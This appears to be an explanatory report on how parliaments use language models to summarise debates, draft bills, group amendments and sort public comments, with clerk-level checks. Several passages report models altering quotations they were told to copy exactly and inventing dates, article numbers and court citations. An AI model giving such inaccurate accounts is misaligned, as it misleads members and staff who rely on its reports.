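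In the first debate, only 26% of provisions stayed on the same side of 0.5 in the larger model's summary, and 19% in the smaller model's. In the second, the figures were 53% and 47%. These numbers probably exaggerate the distortion, because the formula pulls scores in long debates towards 0.5. If nobody replies to any of the arguments, a provision with four supporting arguments and one opposing scores 0.70, but one with 40 and 10 scores 0.55. The software that linked the arguments also agreed with human coders only 68% of the time. A simple count of arguments suggests less distortion by the larger model. In the second debate, supporting arguments made up an average of 50% of the arguments about each provision, compared with 52% in the larger model's summary and 65% in the smaller model's.

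Tritella and colleagues compared their Italian system with Google's NotebookLM, which used the newer Gemini 3, on 15 policy topics. About 5% of NotebookLM's quotations did not match the record word for word, even though it had been told to quote exactly. Some of the changes may have been harmless, but a member would reasonably object to any invented wording inside quotation marks. On average, NotebookLM quoted 95% of the ten parliamentary groups and the Italian system 97%. Six experts were about equally satisfied with both.

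For each topic, the Italian system picks one member per party as the main voice, based on factors such as profession, committee work and past speeches. This could leave out a party colleague who disagrees with that member, even though the dissenter's argument may be the most useful part of the debate for predicting a vote.

### Checks that a clerk can run

Even with better models, a parliament needs to check summaries, since it can't otherwise know which errors remain. Three checks require little enough effort to use routinely.

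The simplest check of a summary is to count omissions speaker by speaker. The clerk lists everyone who spoke and marks whether the summary names them and gives their main point. Suppose 24 people spoke and the summary misses one of the first eight, five of the middle eight and two of the last eight. A short summary may have to leave out a third of the speakers, but the cluster in the middle suggests that the model was not choosing by importance. The clerk should also count omissions by party and language, and combine the results from many hearings because one is too small a sample. A second LLM can first try to reconstruct each speaker's position from the summary, as Cunningham and colleagues did, so that the clerk can start with the speakers whose positions it could not reconstruct.

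The minority party should also review the draft before it circulates. Its staff know what their members were trying to say and have a strong incentive to object if the summary omits it. They also have an incentive to ask for extra space, so they should cite a passage in the record for each correction. If the clerk and the party still disagree, the summary can include a short note of the objection. Party staff may be less keen to defend members who broke with their party, so those members should get to check their own entries.

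The last check compares a random sample of statements with the recording. Using the transcript instead would miss any error that the speech recognition software introduced. The sample has to be fairly large. If 5% of statements are wrong, a clerk who checks 20 still has a 36% chance of finding no errors. Checking 59 brings that chance below 5%. Few summaries contain that many statements, so the clerk could draw one sample from a week's summaries. Motions, votes and figures deserve a full check every time, because one mistake can misstate what the committee decided.

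These checks use up some of the time that AI saves. If ParlBrief does save an hour per report, a department could spend half an hour checking it and still finish earlier than before.

### What accurate summaries leave out

A summary can pass every check and still leave out something that mattered to the people in the room. Suppose a member asks the head of an AI company whether the company knew about a fault before an accident. He pauses, looks at his lawyer and talks about the company's safety culture. Asked again, he says he would have to check. The third time, he says, "Not to my knowledge." An accurate summary might report that he was not aware of any earlier fault, but leave out the hesitation and evasion that would probably make a member who watched the exchange want to see the company's emails.

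Much of the detail of a hearing or debate is lost before an LLM sees the text. Official transcripts seldom record pauses, and editors tidy up the grammar. Preparing the transcript for an LLM can remove more. *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (2026), a statistical paper that uses German parliamentary speeches, deleted notes of applause and laughter before two LLMs summarised the text. It also dropped contributions of under 50 words and joined a speaker's remarks when only such a contribution separated them. These steps are sensible for the paper's purpose, but in a hearing they would delete a member's short follow-up questions and join the witness's evasive answers into one smooth statement.

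Staged summarisation carries a similar risk, because summarising each speech separately and then sorting the results by theme can separate an answer from the question that prompted it. This matters more in hearings than in European Parliament debates, where members mostly give short speeches. For hearings, it would make more sense to summarise each line of questioning together, from the first question to the last answer, and to state whether the witness answered.

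Software that rates tone is a poor substitute for a summary. A hearing could get a "negative" rating because members were angry with the witness, the witness was describing a fatal accident, or two members disliked each other. DSIT warns that Parlex may miss tone and the broader political context.

Human summaries lose most of this too, and many members would never have watched the recording anyway. For them, an accurate AI summary is better than nothing. The danger is greater for members who would otherwise have attended, because they may lose a direct impression of the witness and some of their own understanding of the subject. In a comparable case, Britain's interior ministry gives officials AI summaries of asylum interviews but still requires them to read all the evidence before deciding a claim, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Alex Norris (2026).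 A legislature could hardly require every member to watch every hearing, but it could expect the few who lead on a bill to watch the hearings on it, and give the others a link to the parts of the video where a witness avoided a question.

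## Drafting bills and amendments

An error in a bill can do more harm than an error in a summary because it can become law. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) suggests that drafting is perhaps what LLMs currently do best in policymaking. This is a judgement rather than a test result, and it mainly concerns fluent first drafts and clearer wording. A bill also has to fit existing law and settle questions its sponsors may never have considered.

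### What a drafter does

A drafter turns instructions about what a law should achieve into text that courts can apply. The table shows which parts of this work software can speed up for the invented AI accident bill, and which decisions a minister or member has to make.

| Part of the work | What AI can do quickly | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Collect definitions from similar laws | Whether a university laboratory counts as a company |
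| Duties | Turn "companies should report" into an enforceable sentence | Who reports, and how soon |
| Powers | Supply standard wording for inspections | Whether inspectors need a warrant |
| Exceptions | List the exceptions in comparable laws | Whether small firms get more time |
| Penalties | Look up the fines for similar offences | How large the fine is |
| Commencement | Write the clause that sets the start date | How long companies get to prepare |
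| Fit with existing law | Search for overlapping duties and outdated cross-references | Which law prevails in a conflict |

The decisions in the right-hand column are why a British first draft goes back to the ministry with so many questions. A chatbot may write the bill without asking them. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, gave ChatGPT a one-line instruction to draft a statute against carrying guns in public places. The February 2024 version returned eight sections. The draft left blanks for the authority that would grant exemptions and for the number of days before the law took effect, and it let the courts choose between fines and prison.

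Those gaps are easy to see, but the draft also contains a policy choice that it doesn't flag. Its definition of a firearm covers any device designed to expel a projectile by an explosive, compressed gas "or any other mechanism". Read literally, this would ban carrying a bow or a toy dart gun in a park.

Newer models would probably fill the blanks with sensible figures. The draft would then look finished, and a busy official might not notice that nobody had chosen those figures. To avoid this, the drafter can tell the model to mark every point the instructions leave open.

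### From instruction to checked text

Suppose the minister's instruction is that companies must tell the regulator about serious AI accidents within two days. An earlier section of the bill already defines "AI system" and "Regulator". An LLM might return this:

> (1) A company that operates an AI system must report any serious accident to the Regulator within two days.
>
> (2) The report must contain all information relevant to the cause of the accident.
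>
> (3) A company that breaches this section is liable to a fine of up to €500,000.
>
> (4) This section comes into force three months after the Act passes.

The draft reads well, but the model supplied the fine and the three months, so the minister has to confirm or change them. The draft also contains two errors that are easy to miss.

The first is that "serious accident" has no definition. If a bank's AI system locks 4,000 customers out of their accounts for a day, the bank can't tell whether it must report this. Cautious companies would report everything, while others would report almost nothing until a court settled the meaning years later. The drafter asks the ministry for a definition, and the minister decides that deaths, injuries needing hospital treatment and losses above €1 million count.

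The second error is a clash with an existing duty. Suppose a Patient Records Act forbids hospitals from disclosing information that identifies a patient. When a hospital's diagnostic system misses a tumour, the patient's scans are relevant to the cause. The new law would require the hospital to send them to the regulator, which the Patient Records Act forbids. Even a careful reader of the draft could miss this, because the conflicting duty is in another law. The minister has to choose between giving the regulator access to the records and accepting less complete reports.

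After these decisions, the first two subsections become four:

> (1) The operator of an AI system must report a serious accident to the Regulator within two days of learning of it.
>
> (2) "Operator" means any person who uses an AI system in the course of a business, a public service or research.
>
> (3) "Serious accident" means an event in which an AI system causes a death, an injury that needs hospital treatment, or a financial loss of more than €1 million.
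>
> (4) The report must contain all information relevant to the cause of the accident, except information that section 12 of the Patient Records Act forbids the operator to disclose.

The checked text also counts the deadline from when the operator learns of the accident, because the first draft would have punished companies for missing deadlines on accidents they had not yet discovered.

To find such errors, a drafter can list every term that determines who must do what and look for its definition. The drafter can then search current law for other duties on the same people in the same situation, and test the text on made-up cases, such as the bank and the hospital, to see whether it gives a clear answer. An LLM can do a first pass on all of this, but a person still has to look for conflicts, because the model's list doesn't show which ones it missed.

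A member who wants to amend a bill to give small firms more time could ask an LLM for the wording and get: "In subsection (1), after 'two days' insert 'or, for a small firm, ten days'." This is useful in parliaments whose professional drafters work mainly for the government. But the amendment needs a definition of "small firm", and it may no longer fit if the committee first adopts another change to subsection (1). Committees also have more amendments to sort when amendments are easier to draft.

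### Three texts drafted with ChatGPT

#### Porto Alegre's water meters

In June 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to draft a bill to stop the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. According to To Vima, he deliberately chose a boring subject and expected the bill to pass easily. ChatGPT took about 15 seconds, according to NDTV's *This City Passed World's First AI-Drafted Law Written By ChatGPT* (2023). Rosário did not tell his colleagues that ChatGPT had written the bill until after it had become law, and he later said they would not even have voted on it if they had known.

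A record from the city council, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, shows that its drafting office revised ChatGPT's text. ChatGPT had written a free-standing law of eight articles. The office turned the first six into a single new article of the city's 1987 water law, deleted the seventh, which would have let the water department make further rules, and kept the eighth, on when the law takes effect. The record contradicts a common account, repeated by the security technologist Bruce Schneier in *How AI Will Change Democracy*, that the council passed the text without any changes.

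The office's drafters also corrected "owner" to "user", and the enacted law, *Lei Complementar Nº 993* (2023), uses their wording. The change matters to tenants because *Lei Complementar Nº 979* (2023), a separate amendment to the water law, makes the user responsible for water bills. Rosário had written "owner" in his prompt, and ChatGPT repeated it through eight articles, with no question about whether he also meant tenants.

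Nobody corrected the statement of reasons that ChatGPT wrote for the bill. It still refers to protecting owners and describes the water department as responsible for the security of the meters. In *Parecer Prévio Nº 713/23* (2023), the council's lawyers noted that the user is normally responsible, though they saw no obstacle to changing this by law. ChatGPT had in effect presented the bill's aim as existing law.

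The bill took 169 days to go from filing to the mayor's signature on 23 November. The drafting office returned its revision after 16 days, but for 14 of them the bill lacked a complete statement of reasons because ChatGPT had hit its length limit and stopped mid-sentence. A committee cleared the bill 7–0 in August, as *Parecer CCJ* (2023) records, and the full council passed it unanimously in October. Even if a human drafter had needed a week for the first version, ChatGPT would have shortened the process by only about 4%.

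#### The Massachusetts disclaimer

Earlier in 2023, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold had openly used ChatGPT to help write *Bill S.31*, on generative AI models. The bill would have required companies to register their large models with the attorney general, assess risks regularly, and either watermark generated text or let users check where it came from. Its last section discloses ChatGPT's help and assigns any errors to the human authors. Finegold thought the technology was not ready to write laws unaided, according to Governing's *Lawmakers Experiment With ChatGPT to Write Bills*.

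The bill defines only two terms, "large-scale generative artificial intelligence model" and "parameter". Its duties fall on any "company" that operates such a model, and it is unclear whether a university counts. The bill also requires companies to get individuals' informed consent before using their data. This is a fairly ordinary privacy rule if "individuals" means customers, but it could make large models almost impossible to train if the word includes everyone whose writing is in the training data. The bill leaves the meaning of "individuals" open, although this may be its most important choice.

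In December 2023 a committee merged the bill with 12 others into *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2023), which has its own definition of AI. The merged bill died at the end of 2024.

#### Arizona's deepfake law

Alexander Kolodin, a member of the Arizona House, used ChatGPT for a much smaller task. KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024) reports that he had it define a deepfake, a convincing digital fake of a real person, and that several lawyers reviewed the wording. The definition in his bill, *candidates; digital impersonation; injunctive relief*, has five requirements. The enacted law, *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person*, keeps the first two word for word. Someone must have used "deep generative methods and artificial intelligence techniques" to fake a likeness or voice, and the fake must have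 been meant to deceive.

Legislators reworded the other three and added an unconditional exclusion for parody. Neither version defines "deep generative methods", so a court may have to decide whether the phrase covers a photo editor with a few AI features.

The law's worst weaknesses seem to lie outside the definition. Coble (2024), a lawyer, argues in *Arizona's new deepfake law is well-Intentioned, but fatally flawed* that most victims can obtain only a court's declaration that a recording is fake, which does not force anyone to take the recording down. In the few cases where victims can claim damages, a publisher can avoid paying by acting within 21 days of learning the truth. Kolodin's original bill had no such grace period; legislators added it during the bill's passage. No member voted against the law in either chamber, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of *HB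 2394*, but as in Porto Alegre, a unanimous vote was poor evidence that anyone had checked the text closely.

In the same session, Arizona passed a second deepfake law, *Senate Bill 1359* (2024), which also adds a section numbered 16-1023 to the same part of the state's code. Comparing either bill with the law in force would not have revealed the duplicate number, because neither section existed yet. Drafters and drafting tools therefore have to check other pending bills too.

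### Commercial tools and tests

Companies now sell tools for this work, such as FiscalNote's PolicyNote, which tracks legislation, helps draft bills and forecasts whether they will pass. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports FiscalNote's claim that its clients include federal, state and local agencies. A client list is evidence that governments buy the product, but it gives little indication of how often the drafts contain undefined terms or conflict with other laws.

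*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tests how well models can give the reasoning behind 15 bills from the Romanian Senate, a task closely related to drafting. It compares their answers with the official statements of reasons. The leading commercial models scored above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness in meaning. Models with downloadable weights, which a parliament could run on its own computers, scored much lower, by more than 1.4 standard deviations.

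All the models did adequately on bills that followed a standard pattern, but struggled with politically unusual ones, for which they sometimes made up reasons. An LLM also scored the answers, its scores were bunched together, and answer length may have affected them. The high average is therefore weaker evidence than the contrast between routine and unusual bills. That contrast probably applies to drafting bill text too, since a model's training data includes many commencement clauses but few laws on new problems. Unfortunately, a legislature trying to keep up with fast technological change would mostly need laws on new problems.

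In a better test of drafting, researchers would give the same instructions to several professional drafters, half of whom would use AI. Reviewers who did not know which drafts were written with AI would then count the errors and the policy choices that the drafters had not flagged. The researchers would also need to record how long it took until the text was ready to introduce, because a first draft written quickly may take a long time to fix.

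### Governments that draft with AI

Executive branches have made the boldest claims about speed. In April 2025, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office and an AI system to track the effects of laws and recommend changes. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* reports that officials expect AI to speed up lawmaking, including research, drafting, evaluation and enactment, by up to 70%. The government made this forecast at launch, before the system could have produced any results.

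If the figure means 70% less time, the total speed-up is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. By the formula used for the time budget, even instant text work would achieve this only if text work took up at least 70% of the total time, compared with 30% in the invented budget. The share may well be higher in the Emirates, where the Federal National Council cannot block a bill and there is less parliamentary bargaining. In that case, the forecast would be of little use for predicting speed-ups in other countries' legislatures.

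The government later published a white paper on the system with the consultancy PwC, which is its partner in the programme and so has an interest in its success. The paper's aim is more modest than the 70% figure suggests. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that it puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law" and provides for human oversight.

The US Department of Transportation plans to use a version of Google's Gemini to write regulations, which are binding rules that agencies make under powers given to them by Congress. According to meeting notes obtained by ProPublica, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. He wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. These figures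 are goals and sales talk, and the department does not appear to have measured any of them.

In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule, the part that would bind airlines and railways. Zerzan told the meeting that the department wanted "good enough" and did not need even a "very good rule". US agencies have to show reasoned decision-making, so a court may strike down a carelessly explained rule and force the department to start again. The department has also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so it has fewer people to check the drafts.

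Other programmes start from existing rules. The US Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to repeal and drafts the repeal documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Virginia's governor ordered a pilot in July 2025 in which AI scans the state's regulations for contradictions and redundancies. The Virginia pilot is closer to checking than drafting, and is probably safer because an official can read both rules in a suspected contradiction before anyone changes either.

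### Whose intention a court should look for

When the wording of a law is unclear, courts in many countries ask what the legislature intended. Rabanos and Spaić examine this question for laws worded by a model. They distinguish three kinds of intention. In the accident bill, type intention is the aim of making a law at all, token intention is the aim of making a law with this particular content, and causal intention is the aim of getting companies to report accidents.

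A politician who only writes a prompt can have the first and the third. But Rabanos and Spaić argue that no token intention lies behind words the model chose, so a court can't interpret them by asking what their author meant. Since Porto Alegre, their example, plainly has a valid law, they conclude that legal theory should stop requiring an author's intention. On their view, a text can be law because the relevant community treats it as law.

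A less drastic answer is to treat the members who voted as the law's authors. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Rabanos and Spaić discuss, holds that a lawmaker has to express an intention to make a particular text law. Porto Alegre's councillors did this when they passed the bill, whoever or whatever had drafted it. Rabanos and Spaić note that the intention of a body with many members depends on the procedure it followed rather than on a state of mind. A court could then look at committee reports, amendments and debates, and ignore the model and the prompt. This seems the better approach for ordinary laws. It doesn't help with a phrase that no member considered, but human drafters have also written many such phrases, and courts then rely on ordinary meaning and the law's evident purpose.

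AI-written explanations pose the greater practical danger. Suppose a tenant in Porto Alegre has to pay for a stolen meter and sues. The law protects "the user", so the tenant should win. But a judge who consulted the statement of reasons would read, in sentences that ChatGPT wrote and the drafting office did not change, that the law was meant to protect property owners. The Romanian results suggest that AI-written statements will be least reliable for unusual bills, where courts most need guidance. Sponsors should therefore write the statement of reasons themselves, or at least check it against the final text as carefully as they check the bill.

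### Staff and lobbyists as authors

A common reply to worries about AI authorship is that legislators rarely write their own bills. Legal experts told NPR that members often rely on staff and sometimes adopt a lobbyist's text with few or no changes. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, added that AI could reduce human error and prejudice in lawmaking. A bill does not become illegitimate because someone else drafted it, since members make it law by voting for it and answer to voters for it.

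The comparison with staff is still imperfect. A member can ask a human drafter why the bill says "user", and the drafter can recall the tenant who prompted the choice. An LLM will give a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with how it chose the word. Staff, unlike an LLM, can also lose their jobs over a bad draft. Fourie and colleagues therefore want a named person to answer for each decision a model contributes to, and fuller disclosure when the model supplies substance rather than just polishing the wording.

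The comparison with lobbyists is hardly reassuring, because legislatures have good reason to distrust lobbyists' drafts too. A lobbyist at least has a known client, so members know which clauses to read suspiciously. AI could make those clauses harder to find. Schneier warns of "micro-legislation", a change as small as one word or punctuation mark that benefits somebody, and expects AI to be good at slipping such changes into large bills. In the accident bill, changing "an injury that needs hospital treatment" to "an injury that needs prolonged hospital treatment" would spare companies from reporting many accidents, and a reader could easily take the extra word for a clarification.

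## Analysing amendments, evidence and public submissions for committees

A member can catch a word like "prolonged" only by reading the amendment that inserts it, and a committee may receive thousands of amendments two days before the debate. The committee may also receive more written evidence and public comments than its staff can read closely. Software can sort all this text in minutes, but its mistakes are hard to notice because nobody may ever read a text it has misfiled.

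### Grouping amendments

Members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, can usually file amendments until 48 hours before a debate. A report by two members for the Assemblée nationale (2026) counts the amendments filed for the chamber by the end of the year after each election. The number rose from about 43,000 after the 2012 election to 44,000 after 2017 and 84,000 after 2022, then fell to 52,000 after 2024.

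Once the deadline passes, staff work out which part of the bill each amendment would change, put the amendments in order and group identical ones. Since early 2025, software has filled in the relevant law and article for amendments that would add a new article to a bill. The Assemblée nationale planned to start using another program by mid-2026, which compares the wording of amendments and proposes groups of identical ones for staff to accept or reject. An LLM also summarises each amendment's purpose in one sentence, at 60 amendments a minute, so a bill with 3,000 amendments takes 50 minutes. The Sénat, the upper house, also sorts amendments with AI, but told COSAC early in 2026 that it was still evaluating its tools.

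These tools make it more likely that the rapporteur, the member who leads on the bill, knows what is in every amendment before the debate starts. The vote doesn't happen any sooner, because the 48 hours stay the same. One user told the Assemblée's interviewers that it was "humanly impossible" to tabulate 100 to 200 amendments by hand in the time available. But a summary of an amendment's purpose may not describe its effect. The sponsor of the "prolonged" amendment would probably say that the word clarifies the definition, and a summary that repeated this would help to hide the change.

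The Italian Senate has used a system called GEM since 2016. Senate rules require votes first on amendments that delete a whole article, then on those that replace it, then on partial changes and finally on new articles. GEM proposes a voting order and staff approve it, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *L'intelligenza artificiale in Senato* (2025). A component called Similis groups amendments with similar wording.

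Agnoloni, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Similar Amendments at the Italian Senate*, explain how Similis works. It removes very common words, reduces the others to their stems and counts them. It then calculates the similarity of two amendments:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists of word counts. To get a · b, the program multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in a. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Similis puts amendments in the same group only if every pair in the group scores at least 0.8.

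Take three invented amendments to the AI accident bill. Amendment A is "Replace 'two days' with 'ten days'", B is "Replace 'two days' with 'twelve days'", and C is "Give firms ten days instead of two".

| Pair | Similarity | Does the program group them? | Do they have the same effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6/7 = 0.86 | Yes | No |
| A and C | 4/√42 = 0.62 | No | Yes |

Agnoloni and colleagues compared the program's groups of amendments with groups that committee staff had made by hand. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance, the program scored 0.95 on a bill with 659 amendments but 0.71 on one with 1,247. Many amendments to the second bill differed only in which numbered item they would delete, so their wording was almost identical but their legal effects were completely different. Some read only "Delete the article", with the article's number stored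 elsewhere. The score for the second bill rose to 0.87 when the researchers used software to convert each reference to a part of the bill into a single code.

The evidence that comparing amendments by meaning works better than comparing their words is weak so far. Sajeva, Iannucci and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering Amendments with Semantic Embeddings*, tested language models that represent each text by its meaning. On almost the same set of amendments, their system scored 0.73, better than Similis without the reference codes (0.71) but worse than Similis with them. It also confused identical texts that applied to different articles. Newer LLMs would probably do better, but they would still need data on which article each amendment changes.

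The UK House of Commons uses a similar tool for written questions, which members send to ministers. The tool lists earlier questions that are at least 80% similar to a new one, and staff decide whether the new question breaks the rule against repetition. In UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), a member asked how accurate the tool was, and the reply described it as helpful but gave no accuracy figure. The 80% threshold refers to how alike two texts are, not how often staff agree with the result.

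Amendments with identical wording can have different legal outcomes. The French constitution bars members of parliament from proposing amendments that increase public spending. Staff who apply this rule want AI to find similar past amendments, to make their decisions faster and more consistent. The Assemblée nationale's *Les irrecevabilités* (2026) gives the example of a bill that would pay each participant in an event €100. An amendment to cut the payment to €50 is allowed because staff may compare it with the bill. The same €50 payment would break the rule if staff could compare it only with current law, under which participants get nothing. The staff therefore want the tool to show when the basis for comparison has changed. They also note that a person still has to check every amendment, so a tool that proposes decisions would save little time on the obvious cases.

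For every group the software proposes, a clerk can compare the article each amendment changes, its numbers and its negatives. This catches amendments that don't belong together, but not matches the software missed. To estimate how many it missed, two staff members can group a sample of amendments by hand without seeing the software's groups. Sponsors should also see the groups before the debate, because a member whose amendment is in the wrong group could lose the chance to argue for it.

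### Answering members' questions about a bill

Members also need answers to specific questions, such as whether a hospital would have to report a tumour that its AI system missed. Software can search the bill, current law and written evidence for relevant passages. An LLM can then write an answer based on them, linking each claim to a passage so that staff can check that the passage supports it. In the invented bill, a serious accident includes "an injury that needs hospital treatment". The correct answer is that the text leaves open whether a missed tumour counts as an injury, and a confident yes or no from an LLM would be a guess.

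Many members' offices probably use public chatbots instead. In March 2026 the Assemblée nationale sent a questionnaire to 2,600 members and assistants. Of the 425 who gave usable answers, 85% used AI, although AI users may have been more likely to reply. Among the AI users who described their habits, 63% used ChatGPT and 53% used AI to summarise documents.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, the Romanian study of AI-written reasons for bills, suggests what can happen when a model has to answer without the right documents. The six models saw only a description of the legal changes in each bill. Each model wrote reasons for each of the 15 bills five times, and the table shows its average scores out of 5.

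| Model | Overall closeness | Coverage of arguments | Accuracy of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the two GPT-5 models overall but did worse on facts. It often found the right kind of argument but supported it with a wrong date or an invented article number or institutional reference. A busy member could easily miss such errors because the argument around them makes sense. Average closeness fell from 4.53 for the easiest bills, which carried out EU directives or changed procedures, to 3.93 for one that reserved money for a religious institution.

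The scores look better than they are, because the LLM that judged the answers never gave less than 3. The three leading models may also have scored higher because they wrote about twice as much as the others. All six models are now out of date. The task was harder than most questions from members, since a parliamentary tool could look up the official reasons.

Even with the documents, a tool will sometimes lack the answer, and it should indicate this instead of guessing. Suppose members ask 100 questions and the tool can't answer 20 of them. If it guesses on all 20, members get 20 wrong answers. If it guesses on one in ten of those, they get two.

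A parliament should therefore test how often a model guesses before relying on it. Staff could write 50 questions about a bill, including 20 that the documents don't answer, and count how often the model invents something. They would still have to check its sources in daily use. In its guide, the Assemblée nationale (2026) tells users of outside AI tools to do the same. When the Assemblée tested specialised tools for public procurement, some cited court rulings that did not exist, and staff lost time checking those citations.

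### Sorting public submissions

Suppose 10,000 people and organisations comment on the AI accident bill. An LLM can read the comments in batches, list the topics in each batch, such as "the two-day deadline is too short", and then merge topics that overlap. Staff should correct and approve the list before the LLM rereads the comments and assigns each one to one or more topics, because a comment can't be assigned to a topic that isn't on the list.

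The British government built a tool called Consult to do this. Its first live use, in 2025, was on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew more than 2,000 responses. The British government's evaluation compared Consult's topic assignments with those of human reviewers and reported an F1 score of 0.76. F1 combines precision, the share of the software's assignments that are right, with recall, the share of the right assignments that it finds:

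F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are both 0.76, the software finds 76 of every 100 correct assignments and adds 24 wrong ones. That is good enough to show roughly which topics are common, but not to decide which comments staff can skip. Human reviewers disagree too, so the score is hard to judge without knowing how closely two reviewers would have agreed. The score is also weaker evidence of accuracy if the reviewers saw the software's choices before making their own.

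Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The government reported that this took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If 22 hours was the total staff time, the experts had less than two seconds per response, so they can't have reread them all.

Links from each topic back to the original comments make the results easier to check. Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, reports that in a consultation of California public employees, officials could trace each recommendation to particular people's comments. Koshy and Mordue (2025), in *Strengthening democracy*, had an LLM suggest policies based on Canadian parliamentary debates on three bills, and matched every suggestion with a quotation from the record. The quotations help to catch invented policies, but not arguments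 that the LLM left out. Their instructions also required three conservative and three liberal policies per bill, however many the debate contained.

### How a rare objection disappears

Committees usually want to see the most common topics first. Suppose the accident bill also requires the regulator to publish every report within a day. Three security engineers point out that a published report could show attackers how to exploit a fault before other companies have fixed it. This objection is decisive, because the bill would make some accidents more likely. Sorted by main topic, the 10,000 comments look like this:

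| Main topic | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The two-day deadline is too short | 4,100 | 41% |
| The fines are too high | 2,600 | 26% |
| The bill is a good idea | 1,900 | 19% |
| "Serious accident" is too vague | 1,100 | 11% |
| Small firms need financial help | 297 | 2.97% |
| Published reports would help attackers | 3 | 0.03% |

A list of the top five topics leaves out the only objection that shows the bill to be dangerous. The objection might not even be recorded as a separate topic. If the LLM reads 100 comments at a time and lists the ten most common topics in each batch, the engineers' comments will probably fall into three different batches and make none of the lists. The LLM may then put them under "other" or a vaguely related topic.

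Checking a random sample would not help much either. If staff read 200 of the 10,000 comments, they have a 94% chance of missing all three. A better method is to have the LLM check each comment separately for a reason why the bill would fail, break another law or cause harm. If it marks 2% of the comments, staff have 200 to read, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. They can test the method by hiding ten invented comments with serious, unusual objections among the real ones and counting how many the LLM marks.

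How often a point is raised still matters for some purposes. The 4,100 complaints about the deadline suggest that it worries many people, and the committee should find out why. But people choose whether to comment, so the counts don't measure public opinion as a survey of a random sample would. They are also easy to manipulate.

### Floods of amendments and comments

On 23 September 2015, the Italian Senate received 82,730,460 amendments to a constitutional reform bill, all generated by an algorithm. The Senate, which reports this figure, calls it probably a world record. It is about 116 times the number of amendments that the Senate voted on between 2001 and mid-2025. Voting on all of them at one a minute, day and night, would have taken 157 years.

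Opposition members sometimes file large numbers of amendments to delay a bill, a form of filibustering. *Automated Clustering of Similar Amendments* (Notarstefano, 2016) describes how an Italian senator did this with software originally written to make many versions of a web page. The user writes one text and gives alternatives for some of the words, and the program produces every combination. With two alternatives in each of 27 places, it produces more than 134 million versions.

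GEM, then still experimental, sorted the 82.7 million amendments within three days, but senators still did not have time to vote on them. The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, ruled nearly all of them inadmissible because examining them would have set a precedent for blocking parliament indefinitely. This was probably the only workable response to so many amendments. In other cases this power would be dangerous, because a president allied with the government could reject a few hundred serious amendments for the same reason. A published limit on amendments per member would be more predictable, though it would also restrict members with many legitimate objections.

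LLMs make flooding harder to handle because they can produce amendments that differ in substance as well as wording. A program like Similis can group a million near-copies, but it can't dismiss a thousand amendments that each make a slightly different change. The two members who reported to the Assemblée nationale think AI has considerably increased the risk of mass filing and want the Assemblée to prepare for it now.

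Public comments are even easier to fake, since almost anyone can send them. Weinberg writes that at least 20,000 AI-generated comments reached Southern California's air pollution authority, which then dropped a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. Weinberg says the comments appear to have contributed to the decision. That is hard to prove, because genuine opposition could have been enough to defeat the plan.

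A California state senator, Christopher Cabaldon, responded with Senate Bill 1159. As introduced, the bill would specify that AI systems, robots and other nonhuman entities are not a "person" or a "member of the public" under the state's laws on public records and open meetings. An agency could then disregard comments that an AI agent sent on its own behalf. The definition alone would not settle the harder question of whether comments count when a real person sends one written by AI, or when a campaign sends thousands in real people's names. Weinberg supports the bill as a statement of principle but notes that it is difficult to verify at scale which comments come from humans.

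Software that detects AI-written text is unlikely to solve this. The Assemblée nationale considered using it to check its own staff's work but found it unpromising because its reliability had been repeatedly criticised. Even a perfect detector would penalise people who use AI for good reasons, such as a resident who needs help writing in a second language.

### Identity checks and anonymous comments

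An identity check instead tests whether a comment comes from a real person who has sent only one. It would have made the California flood harder to carry out if the senders had used false names. It would not stop a company from persuading thousands of real people to submit its text. It would also deter people who lack official documents or are unwilling to hand over personal data to comment on a bill.

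Anonymity matters most to people who have something to lose. Suppose an engineer knows that her employer hid three AI accidents. Her evidence could change the bill, but she may not send it if the committee will publish her name or she fears it will leak. A strict identity rule would keep out one of the most useful comments, while well-funded campaigns would find ways to comply.

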